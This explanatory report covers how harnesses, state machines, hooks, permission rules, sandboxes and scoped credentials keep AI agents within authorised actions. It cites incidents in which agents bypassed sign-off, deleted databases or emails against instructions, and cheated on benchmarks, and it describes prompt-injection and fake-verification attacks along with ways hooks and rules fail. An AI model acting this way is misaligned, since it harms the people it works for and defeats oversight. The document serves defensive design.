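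Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of unauthorised action. The overall rate of unauthorised action was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), because effort affected models differently. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so more often. Repeated runs gave worse results than single runs, as they did for success rates on customer-service tasks. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran 30 of the cases three times in every configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the sets of three.

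Agents that asked the user a question before finishing took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This difference may not mean that asking keeps an agent within its limits, because in 68% of the unauthorised runs that included a question, the agent asked its first question only after taking an unauthorised action.

### Obstacles and requests for exceptions

AuthorizationBench has 14 triggers, including an inconvenient rule and a persuasive bystander, but Zhang, Li and colleagues report no separate rate for any of them. Their only comparison is between ordinary pressure and malicious material, on 87 pairs of otherwise matched tasks. Ordinary pressure caused more unauthorised actions, but the results don't separate the effect of obstacles from that of, for example, vague wording.

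Real incidents suggest, but do not prove, that obstacles make agents more likely to skip steps or exceed their instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, describes how Amazon's Kiro agent set out to fix a bug in 2025, bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems, and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access, so it may have worked around the sign-off to reach its goal, or it may never have encountered it.

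*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that agents on long programming tasks began to cheat before the first compaction, while the rules against cheating were still in the prompt, so lost context can't explain why they started. They may have overridden the rules because the honest solution was hard, or they may have misjudged what counted as cheating.

The main evidence on users who press for an exception is still SOPBench, where users easily talked agents into ignoring the rules. AuthorizationBench doesn't test this, because its simulated user speaks only when the agent asks. These requests are hard for agents partly because some users are entitled to an exception. Yue could have cancelled her own rule about the inbox at any time, but the customer with the broken coffee machine can't waive the shop's rule about supervisors. An agent that refunds her after she insists may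 have mistaken her for someone who can approve the refund, or may have given in.

### Finding the cause after the fact

If a harness saves the exact prompt behind each tool call, anyone can tell whether the agent had lost the rule by checking whether the prompt contains it. The log does not distinguish the other causes, because it contains the same forbidden call whether the model misread the rule, overrode it or failed to take it into account. Researchers can narrow down the cause by repeating the rule or wording it more plainly and seeing whether behaviour changes. AuthorizationBench does not separate these causes, because its judge records only whether an unauthorised action happened.

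An agent's explanation of why it broke a rule is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards in response to an accusation. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Taken literally, this means the agent overrode the rule, which contradicts Yue's view that compaction had removed it. But her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have given the same answer in either case. Replit's coding agent made a similar admission in 2025, when it reported that it had deleted a company's database "without permission" during a freeze on changes. Such replies may correctly describe what the agent did, and the logs can confirm that. The prompt that Yue's agent received just before its first deletion would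 show whether her rule was still there, but the news reports don't quote it.

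## How does an external state machine decide whether an agent may move on?

A state machine lets the harness check every call an agent requests against the job's current state and a log of receipts, and block forbidden actions before they happen. A saved prompt can only be used afterwards, to see whether the agent still had its rule.

### The machine and the check

A state machine that controls an agent's workflow has six parts:

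- S, a finite set of states
- s₀, the state in which every job starts
- F, the states in which a job is over
- A(s), the tools that the agent may call in state s
- G(s, a, L), a guard that is true or false for a requested call a, given the log L
- δ(s, a, r), a transition function that gives the next state once call a has returned result r

The guard depends on what happened before the tool call, and the transition function depends on what the call returned. A workflow needs both because a supervisor can refuse a refund. Running the approval tool shows only that the agent requested approval, so the state machine has to use the result to decide whether the refund may go ahead.

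For each proposed call, the harness does the following:

```
receive a proposed call a for case c
load the state s and log L of case c
if the tool in a is not in A(s):   refuse, and list the allowed tools
if G(s, a, L) is false:            refuse, and name the missing condition
r = run a
add a and r to L                   (the receipt)
s = δ(s, a, r)
save s and L
return r to the model
```

The harness should finish one tool call before it starts the next on the same case. A model can request several calls in one turn, and if the harness loads the state "approved" for two payment requests before it saves "paid" for either, both payments run.

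### A refund, call by call

For the broken coffee machine, the states and rules might look like this:

| State | Allowed tool | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified (start) | `verify_identity` | None | Identified, if the details match an account |
| Identified | `check_order` | The order belongs to this customer | Eligible or Declined |
| Eligible | `request_approval` | The charge and amount match the order | Approved or Declined |
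| Approved | `pay_refund` | The log holds an approval for this charge and amount | Paid, once the payment provider returns a reference |
| Paid, Declined (end) | None | | |

Suppose that the purchase is charge 4471. The agent tries to pay early, then claims an approval that it doesn't have, and finally completes the refund properly:

| Model's output | What the harness does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
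| `verify_identity` with the customer's details | Runs it and logs a match | Identified |
| `check_order(4471)` | Runs it and logs "eligible, $620" | Eligible |
| `pay_refund(4471, 620)` | Refuses, because this state doesn't allow payment | Eligible |
| A statement that the supervisor has approved, then `pay_refund(4471, 620)` | Logs no approval and refuses the call again | Eligible |
| `request_approval(4471, 620)` | Runs it and logs the supervisor's yes | Approved |
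| `pay_refund(4471, 620)` | Finds the matching approval, pays and logs the reference | Paid |

The final payment needs its guard even though the state is already "approved", because without it the agent could get approval for $620 and then pay $6,200.

### Why the agent must not write the state

In early 2025, a Salesforce engineer tested a refund agent by typing "my very valid and very verified email". Mui recounts in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. A state machine would not have prevented this if the model itself had filled in a "verified" field. In Salesforce's later design, the workflow continues only after a verification function returns success.

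Salesforce advises developers to use code, never the model, to set any variable that opens a gate, because the model may or may not set it, depending on the conversation.

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate records. The agent writes a "claimed state", which describes the progress it believes it has made. The harness keeps an "authoritative state", which the agent has no permission to change. Only the authoritative state determines what happens next.

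The agent's own notes are still useful. In *MarkovSim*, the harness for engineering simulations, the agent keeps notes on each failed attempt so that it doesn't repeat a fix. But the harness produces the summary of the structural model's contents, and regenerates it from the simulation software's database every time a step is committed. If the agent wrongly notes that it has added a load to a beam, the next summary won't list the load.

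### Three ways to advance the machine

Depending on the design, the machine moves to the next state when the model requests it, when a receipt arrives, or when an ordinary program runs its next line.

In *MarkovSim*, an agent requests each move by calling a `transition` tool, whose only argument is the name of the next state. The harness applies the move if it is permitted from the current state. This keeps the agent from jumping from planning to execution, but it doesn't establish that the work in between was good. The agent runs the checks on each step and judges whether they passed, so it can still move to "commit" if it misreads a failed check as a pass.

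Cochran's *Statewright* applies this design to coding agents. A planning state allows only tools that read files, and an implementation state adds tools that edit them. If the agent tries to edit while planning, the refusal lists the allowed tools and names the transition to a state where it can edit. The agent must also write a reason for every transition, which helps a person who reads the log later but doesn't prove that what the agent wrote is true.

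This design limits the agent to the listed transitions, and the job stalls if the agent never requests one. A commenter on Statewright suggested that when an agent has to update a ticket in a tracking system, the new ticket status should be a required field in the transition request. The agent then can't request the transition without supplying a status, although it may supply a wrong one.

**Tool results.** The refund machine above advances when a tool returns the right result, so it needs no transition tool. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser version for hospital bookings and similar conversations. Each tool has a list of steps that must come before it, and the agent may call any tool whose list is complete. If a caller changes her mind about the hospital halfway through, the agent can run the hospital check again.

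FlowAgent also applies the rule to some of the agent's replies. The agent must label a message that announces the result of a booking, and the harness blocks that kind of message until the booking tool has run. This helps prevent false claims to customers, which a gate on tool calls alone can't block. However, messages labeled as answers to unrelated questions have no prerequisites, so a model could presumably announce a booking in one of those.

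A state machine that relies on receipts from tools accepts only the kinds of evidence its designer planned for. If a supervisor approves a refund by telephone, no tool returns a result, so the harness blocks a payment that the shop's procedure permits. Prerequisites also need to be specific. "The hospital check has run" remains true after the caller switches to another hospital, so the guard must verify that the check covered the current one.

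**An ordinary program.** In the LLM-as-Code design of Qi and colleagues, the refund would look roughly like this:

```
customer = verify_identity(details)
order = check_order(customer)
fault = ask_model("What is wrong with the product?", message)
if order.eligible and supervisor_approves(order, fault):
    pay_refund(order)
```

The model cannot propose an early payment, because the program chooses each next step. For a job such as summarising eight web pages, a three-line loop visits every page once, whereas a model that picks the next page at each turn may fetch one twice and miss another. Prompts also stay shorter, because each call to the model contains the parts of the program that led to it and one-line summaries of the finished parts. The prompt therefore grows with how deeply the calls are nested, not with the number of steps taken.

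The agent loses the most flexibility here. If the customer breaks off to ask for an exchange and the programmer wrote no branch for exchanges, the program can't offer one. Qi and colleagues make this less rigid by having the program prompt the model for the next stage and branch on its answer, though the programmer must still have written every branch. Part of the program can also run a loop in which the model chooses each action, up to a fixed number of steps.

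They support the design with results from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted three of the benchmark's domains, with at most 15 steps per task:

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the public leaderboard (up to 100 steps) | Same model inside the program (up to 15 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
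| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

These gains are large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who controls the sequence. The left-hand figures come from a leaderboard rather than a matched run, so the two agents may also have differed in their prompts and tools. The paper's overall scores, 86.8% against 80.4% for the best rival, aren't directly comparable either, because no single weighting of the three domains gives both numbers.

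### StateGate's parts, proof and trial

StateGate uses receipts to decide whether an agent may move on, but checks them once per stage instead of at every call. Its state file records progress, its validator checks the evidence, and its orchestrator runs the stages in order.

The orchestrator starts each stage with a fresh agent and gives it a shared introduction and only that stage's instructions and tools, so the agent cannot read later instructions or call later tools. When the agent stops, the validator checks the files it produced. If nothing is missing, the orchestrator saves the new state and starts the next stage. Otherwise, it adds a list of the missing items to the prompt and runs the stage again. If items are still missing after a fixed number of retries, it halts the job and reports a failure.

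The evidence is weaker than the payment reference in the refund example because the agent writes many of the files that the validator examines. A gate that only counts files would accept empty ones. Huang and colleagues argue that faking the files takes too much effort to be worthwhile. That may be true of a detailed analysis, but a model can create an empty file with almost no effort.

They also offer a proof that gates keep working however long the context becomes. They assume that the chance of a model acting on a written instruction falls towards zero as the context grows. If a job has m required steps, each depends on such an instruction, and failures are independent, then the chance of completing all of them is at most q^m, where q is the chance for the most reliable step. If an external gate decides instead, and errs with probability δ at each decision, the chance becomes

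(1 − δ)^m

This formula doesn't include context length, and it equals 1 when δ is 0. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the compliance rate of gated rules is "identically one" therefore holds only if the gates never err. With a 1% error rate and 20 gates, the formula gives 82%. The formula also applies only if the agent can't bypass the gates.

More importantly, the formula leaves out the agent. Even with a perfect gate, the agent may fail to produce the required evidence, and StateGate then halts the job. A halted job hasn't completed its required steps, so the completion rate can be well below 100% even when δ is 0. A long context could still cause this failure. The safer conclusion is that every job that reaches the end has passed every gate, provided the gates check the right things and can't be bypassed.

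An agent can pass every gate without completing the work, because the proof counts a step as complete whenever its gate approves it. A gate that approved everything would score 100%. StateGate has a sensible test for this fault: before use, it damages sample files and confirms that each gate reports an error.

Huang and colleagues used a security audit for the trial, in which the agent had to find a hidden flaw that let users bypass a login check. The agent had to extract the program's files, decompile them (turn them back into readable code), examine them and trace the login logic. The researchers compared four arrangements. Two used LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps. One of these two had gates between stages but relied on the agent's own report that a stage was finished.

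| | One long prompt | LangGraph | LangGraph with gates | StateGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 34.7 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 66.5 |
| Files decompiled | 6 | 0 | 25,232 | 178 |
| Files examined | 6 | 0 | 19 | 178 |
| Flaw found | No | No | No | Yes |

The gated LangGraph agent decompiled 25,232 files but examined only 19, which shows how a stage can look finished when nothing checks what the agent did with the stage's output.

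The trial is weak evidence that StateGate works in general. It covers one task and one flaw, and Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so chance could explain which arrangement found the flaw. They also picked a flaw that an agent would miss if it skipped any stage, which favours a system built to prevent skipping. StateGate changed the prompts, the tool lists, the use of a fresh agent per stage and the checking of evidence all at once, so any of these might have made the difference. The agent's decision to decompile 178 files rather than 25,000 might also have made the difference, and a gate that counts files wouldn't determine that choice.

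A security audit also produces files at every stage, whereas a refund depends partly on conversations. Huang and colleagues accept that some rules can't become gates and use four questions to decide which rules stay in the prompt.

### From StateFlow to Agent Script

Early work used state machines more to focus the model than to restrain it. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divided a database task into states such as observing the tables, solving the problem and verifying the answer, each with its own short instruction. The harness chose the next state by looking for fixed strings in the output, so the word "Error" led to an error-handling state. When the output was too varied for that, a language model judged whether to move on. The paper's definition of a state machine includes states, a start state, end states and a transition function, but no guards that refuse a call.

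On 1,034 database questions, GPT-3.5 answered 63.7% correctly with StateFlow and 50.7% with ReAct, where a single prompt describes the whole task. StateFlow also cut the cost from $17.70 to $3.82, mainly because the harness no longer sent a long prompt with every call. Part of the accuracy gain came from a better procedure rather than the states. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow StateFlow's order of steps, GPT-3.5 reached 57.7%. The rewrite didn't help GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 60.2% with the original prompt, 57.9% with the rewritten one and 69.3% with StateFlow. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

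A year later, FlowAgent added a way to refuse the model's actions. Before the model acts, it receives information from the harness about which steps are unavailable. After the model proposes an action, a second check rejects it if its prerequisites are missing, and the model tries again. Shi and colleagues tested this on conversations in which simulated users changed their minds, skipped ahead or dodged questions. On the paper's in-house dataset, GPT-4o met the user's main goal in 32% of these conversations with FlowAgent, compared with 18% for the best prompt-only version.

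They then removed the two checks in turn, again with users who went off script:

| Success rate | In-house | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.3% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Advance guidance only | 55.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Neither | 43.8% | 12.5% | 7.7% |

On the in-house and STAR datasets, nearly all the benefit came from telling the model in advance, and the refusals added less than two points. On SGD, the reverse was true. The full system's in-house score here is much higher than in the paper's main results for off-script conversations, so only the differences between rows are informative. The measure also records whether the user got what she wanted, not whether the agent broke a rule on the way, so it could miss the main benefit of a refusal.

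Salesforce uses this pattern in Agentforce, a mass-market product. The version generally available since February 2026 includes Agent Script, a language in which developers combine fixed logic with instructions for the model. A compiler turns the script into a graph. A state-machine engine follows the graph and calls the model only at points that contain instructions for it.

Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer. A variable called `validation_passed` starts as false, and code sets it to true only after checking the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. Until then, the platform leaves the transfer tool off the list it sends to the model. When the tool appears, its arguments come from the values the code checked, so the model can't enter the wrong amount.

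Hiding a tool in this way interferes with prompt caching. Model providers store the unchanged beginning of a prompt so that processing it again takes less computation, but a user of Statewright noted that changing the tool list discards the stored copy. This is one reason a harness might show every tool and refuse the wrong calls instead.

Even a product built for enforcement can skip a check. Salesforce's Agent Script has a block for code that runs after the model's turn, which Salesforce describes as a place to enforce business rules. But if an action is set to show its output directly to the user, the platform ends the turn early and skips that block. Salesforce advises developers to move any essential logic to the start of the next stage.

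### Saving the state is not enforcing it

LangGraph saves a workflow's state after each step, so a job interrupted by a crash or a wait for a person can resume from its last recorded state, as LangChain's *durable execution* documentation describes. A gate has a different purpose, which is to control whether the agent may move on. If a developer's code sets a field called "approved" based only on the model's output, LangGraph saves and restores that field just as it would a real approval.

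Developers can build enforcement on top of LangGraph by writing guards that depend on tool results. LangGraph's state saving does not provide these guards. *MarkovSim* uses LangGraph to run the state machine that checks each requested move.

Restoring a saved state can also cause actions to be repeated. LangChain warns that when a LangGraph job pauses for a person and then resumes, the interrupted step starts again from its beginning. If that step messages the supervisor and then waits for an answer, the supervisor gets a second message once the answer arrives. Similarly, a step that pays the customer and then waits for someone to confirm the paperwork would pay her twice.

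LangChain tells developers to wrap such actions in units called tasks, whose results the framework saves and reuses when the job resumes. Developers can also split the step in two, so that the first step performs the action and the second waits. A developer on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, complained that this felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

Neither remedy covers a crash that happens after an action succeeds but before it is recorded. The blog post *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints* describes a refund that succeeds just before the program crashes, leaving no record of the payment. After the restart, this looks the same as a refund that never happened. Requiring receipts makes the problem worse, because the log holds a valid approval and no payment, so every guard is satisfied and the harness pays again.

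The usual way to avoid paying a refund twice after a crash is to make the payment request idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The harness creates a unique reference for the refund and saves it before contacting the payment provider. After a crash, it repeats the request with the same reference, and a provider that supports this returns the result of the first payment instead of making a second one. If the provider doesn't support it, the harness has to check whether the payment went through or hand the case to a person.

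Actions can also be duplicated without a crash. In Agent Script, the block that runs before the model's turn runs again after every tool call and every new message from the user. Salesforce warns against putting record changes or calls to outside systems there unless repeating them is acceptable. It also describes agents that call the same tool repeatedly because the tool's condition remains true after the first call. The refund machine avoids this by moving to "paid", a state that allows no tools. In Agent Script, the developer has to close the gate explicitly, for example with a variable that records whether the action has run.

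A restored state can also be out of date. When StateGate resumes a job, it skips the stages that have already passed without rechecking them. That is reasonable for an audit whose files haven't changed. But if a bank accepts an approval for only 30 minutes and the system is down for an hour, the state still reads "approved" when the job resumes. The guard has to compare the time of the approval with the current time just before it releases the payment.

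## Where in the system can a forbidden action be refused?

The refund machine refuses an early payment inside the harness, just before the payment function runs. The harness is only one of the places where software can stop the payment. From the model outwards, there are six points of refusal:

| Point | What it can check | What it misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools offered to the model | Which tools the job needs at this stage | The arguments of a call; other tools with the same effect | The developer, or a user through the settings |
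| Hook (a script that runs before each tool call) | The whole request, and anything the script can look up, such as an approval log | What a permitted command does once it is running | Anyone who can edit the settings file |
| Permission rules of the harness | The tool's name and the text of its arguments | The same action in another form; usually, earlier steps | The user, or an organisation that manages the settings |
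| Operating-system sandbox | The files and network addresses that a running program tries to reach | The purpose of a permitted connection | The user, or an organisation that manages the settings |
| Scope of the credentials | Whose credential it is and which operation it covers | Whether the procedure allows the operation yet | Whoever issues the credential, within what the service supports |
| Receiving service | The operation and the record it affects, whatever route the request took | Steps taken elsewhere, unless the request must include proof of them | The company that runs the service |

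Checks near the model have the most information about the procedure but are the easiest to bypass. A payment provider, by contrast, handles every payment request but normally has no record of whether the shop's supervisor approved it.

### A test from 1972

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a check of this kind needs to be secure. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did nothing about a malicious user with legitimate access. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

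The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- The system invokes it on every access.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argues that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be protected and verified too. The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed this way. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. That made the operating system part of the security mechanism, but nobody could fully verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

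An agent is usually not malicious, but it resembles Anderson's user in having legitimate access and making requests that nobody can fully predict.

### Taking a tool off the list

The harness can leave a forbidden tool out of the prompt, as Salesforce's platform does with the bank-transfer tool until its checks have passed. Claude Code does the same when a user denies a whole tool, according to Anthropic. A developer who controls how the model generates text can also mask tokens so the model can't write a forbidden tool's name.

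A list of tool names is easy to verify, so it does well on Anderson's third requirement. However, it can't restrict a tool's arguments, such as the amount of a refund. Removing a tool also doesn't fully block an action when another tool on the list has the same effect. A coding agent, for example, usually has a general command tool that can do much of what the specialised ones do.

### When a hook fails

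A hook can check arguments, because Claude Code passes it the tool's name and full input before the call runs. The script can also consult other records, so it could look for a supervisor's approval of charge 4471. What happens next depends on how the script ends, as Anthropic documents:

| How the hook ends | What happens to the tool call |
|---|---|
| Exit code 2, or code 0 with a printed denial | Claude Code blocks it |
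| Exit code 0 with no decision | It goes on to the permission rules |
| Any other exit code, with no valid decision printed | The hook doesn't stop it |
| The script is missing or can't start | The hook doesn't stop it |
| The script runs out of time | The hook doesn't stop it |

The normal behaviour described in the last three rows breaks Anderson's first requirement. If someone mistypes the path to the refund shop's approval script, the check never runs. Claude Code shows an error notice, but an unapproved payment goes ahead unless some other rule blocks it. Programmers can easily misuse exit code 1, because it conventionally signals failure on Unix systems but doesn't block the call here.

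Since version 2.1.295, a user can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for scripts and web-based hooks, so that a crash, a missing file or a timeout stops the call. But one broken script then halts every call it covers, including valid ones. Blocking valid calls is probably better than letting unchecked ones through when the calls make payments, but probably not when the script only checks code formatting.

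Anthropic advises using permission rules instead of hooks for hard denials, partly because the filter that decides which commands a hook applies to is "best-effort". That advice works for a command the agent must never run, but not for a condition like "no payment before approval", because a permission rule in Claude Code can't check the approval log.

A hook also needs protection from the people and programs that can edit its settings. Users can switch off their own hooks with a single setting, but not those an administrator has installed through managed settings.

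### Rules, modes and plain instructions

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rules: a deny rule refuses a tool call, an ask rule holds it until a person answers, and an allow rule lets it run without asking. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. An allow rule doesn't restrict other calls, which may still run with a person's approval or under a more permissive mode.

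Anthropic says these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, affects only what the model tries to do.

The permission mode determines what happens to calls that the rules don't cover. Manual mode asks a person before many kinds of action, while auto mode has a classifier review actions instead. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompts, but deny rules still block calls, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic says deny rules also apply when a hook has returned "allow".

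One exception is a mod, a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code. On a machine without managed settings or a company login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked. By Anderson's reasoning, the mod is then part of the security mechanism, and whoever installs it has to trust it as much as Claude Code itself.

A more basic weakness of rules on shell commands is that they match the text of the command. A differently written command can run the same program, so Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Even to match the usual forms, Claude Code has to follow links between files and interpret commands that contain other commands, which makes the matcher much harder to verify than a list of tool names.

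The rules can also be changed. Anthropic lists four settings files that Claude Code reads, in addition to the settings that an organisation can deliver centrally. When a user answers a prompt about a shell command with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it doesn't ask before the agent writes to the folder that holds the project's settings. Anthropic recommends that mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

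### Permissions for a single task

Fixed rules have to suit every job an agent might do, so they tend to allow more than any one job needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the permissions to the task, so the agent can make only the calls the task needs. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid one tool under conditions on its arguments. Forbid rules override allow rules, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. It then tells the agent why and suggests trying something else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

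Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list involves summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys and calls the email-sending tool, the software blocks the call because no rule allows it.

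The model that proposes changes to the policy could fall for the planted instruction too, so Progent checks each proposal with a solver. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing new. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

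Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten agent scenarios. They report that agents still completed users' own tasks at the same rate. With other models as the agent, task success without an attack stayed steady or fell slightly.

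These results are weak evidence about the solver's guarantee, because the test setup approved every expansion automatically. Shi, He and colleagues chose this setup to represent the worst case, a careless user who agrees to everything. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates cut successful attacks to 2.5%. So most of the protection came from a short list of permitted calls, written before the agent had read any untrusted data, and from blocking all other calls by default. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review may not take much work.

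The comparison also shows a weakness of controlling only the tool list. In another defence, a language model chose the necessary tools at the start and the harness removed the others. With this approach, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks than with Progent, because the defence could only grant or withhold a whole tool.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that the system doesn't address attacks on what the agent writes.

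The tests also measured resistance to attackers, not whether agents followed a procedure. A Progent rule checks the current call's name and arguments, so enforcing an order such as "approval before payment" requires changing the policy during the task. The first policy would leave out the payment tool, and an update after the supervisor approves would allow it for charge 4471 and $620. But a language model proposes that update and could propose it too early. The solver would correctly report that the update expands the agent's permissions, but whoever reviews the expansion would have to check whether the supervisor had approved the refund.

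### What a sandbox can stop

A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs, regardless of how the command that started it was worded. Anthropic recommends one when file and network restrictions must hold even if a program opens a file indirectly.

Codex relies on a sandbox more openly. OpenAI describes two layers of control, the first of which is a sandbox mode that limits what the model's commands can do, such as where they can write and whether they can use the network. The second is an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically limits Codex to the current project folder.

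A second agent can replace the person who answers those questions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the main agent keeps the same sandbox and the same limits on files and network, and only the reviewer changes. A reviewing model can still approve something it shouldn't, so its review is a weaker safeguard than the sandbox's own limits.

Users can also loosen the sandbox. According to OpenAI, they can set its mode in a configuration file or switch permissions during a session, and full access is one of the options. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company restricts that choice internally, with a requirements file that permits only two modes, one for reading and one for writing within the workspace. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

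A sandbox comes closest of the checks on the agent's own machine to meeting Anderson's first requirement, because programs inside it need the operating system to open files and make connections. It does less well on the third because operating systems are large. It also can't distinguish an approved refund from an unapproved one, because the refund agent needs a connection to the payment provider and both requests go to the same address.

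### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes founder Jer Crane's account on X. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single request to Railway's programming interface (API) removed both the database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

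The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full rights, according to the legal site Mondaq. Railway's API also made deletions immediate and permanent, although its dashboard gave human users 48 hours to undo them.

Railway recovered the data after an outage that lasted more than 30 hours, according to Mondaq. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully restore the last few months of data, but its article may predate the recovery. Railway has since changed the API so that data deleted through it can also be recovered for 48 hours.

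The agent's written safety rules didn't prevent the deletion, and checks in the harness might not have either. Removing the tool that sent the request would have worked, but if that was a general command tool, the agent probably needed it for its ordinary work. A hook or a deny rule would have worked if someone had foreseen a deletion at Railway and written a check that recognised it. A human approval prompt would have given someone a chance to refuse. But the agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a person shown the same request might have made the same guess.

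A sandbox could have blocked the connection to Railway, unless the test work needed it. It could also have stopped the agent from reading the token, if the file containing it was outside the folders the agent was allowed to read.

With a token limited to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request however the agent sent it, but Railway didn't offer limited tokens. The 48-hour delay would have allowed the deletion but let PocketOS undo it. Only Railway could provide these two remedies, so PocketOS could only keep the token away from the agent and store another copy of its backups elsewhere.

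A narrow credential helps less with the coffee machine refund. If the agent holds a credential that can pay refunds, the payment provider will accept it whether or not the supervisor has approved the refund. The shop can instead give the credential only to the program that checks for approval, and make that program the agent's only route to the provider, similar to the single gateway in the AWS design. Every refund the agent requests then has to pass the check, which can be a few lines long, and the agent cannot access the program's code or settings.

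## How are rules about the order of actions written and checked?

The program that guards the shop's refunds checks one condition. Longer procedures have many conditions, and most depend on what the agent has already done. *MENTOR* gives the example of an employee who asks a travel-booking agent for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company's manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything, forbids flights on routes under 500 km and restricts business class.

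Booking a flight on this route is forbidden before the distance check but allowed once the check has returned 700 km. A rule that checks each call in isolation, as Cedar's and Progent's do, must allow the booking call at both times or refuse it at both.

A hand-drawn state machine can tell the two calls apart, but it grows quickly when steps can happen in any order. For five checks that can happen in any order, the machine needs a state for every combination of finished checks, or 2^5 = 32 states. The same procedure takes five lines when written as separate rules, and software can build the machine from the rules.

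### Three rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators for time to the usual "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→):

- G p: p is true at every step from now on
- F p: p is true now or at some later step
- p W q: p is true at every step until q happens, and if q never happens, p stays true to the end

For a trip from x to y, three of the travel rules look like this:

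| Rule in words | Rule in symbols |
|---|---|
| The agent books nothing until it has checked the distance | ¬(train(x,y) ∨ flight(x,y)) W check(x,y) |
| Once a check shows a distance under 500 km, the agent books no flight | G(short(x,y) → G ¬flight(x,y)) |
| The agent must eventually make a booking that succeeds | F(train_ok(x,y) ∨ flight_ok(x,y)) |

Here `flight` is true when the agent calls the booking tool, while `flight_ok` is true only when the tool's result confirms the booking. A failed attempt therefore doesn't satisfy the third rule. Each route has its own copy of the rules, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and a short distance on one route doesn't ban flights on the others.

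An agent can satisfy the first two rules by checking the distance and then stopping, or by doing nothing. Only the third rule requires it to do its job.

### What refusal can enforce

The first two rules are safety rules, which forbid something. An agent breaks a safety rule at a specific call, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. The third rule is an obligation, which requires something to happen. The agent hasn't broken it while the job is still running, because it could still make the booking at the next step.

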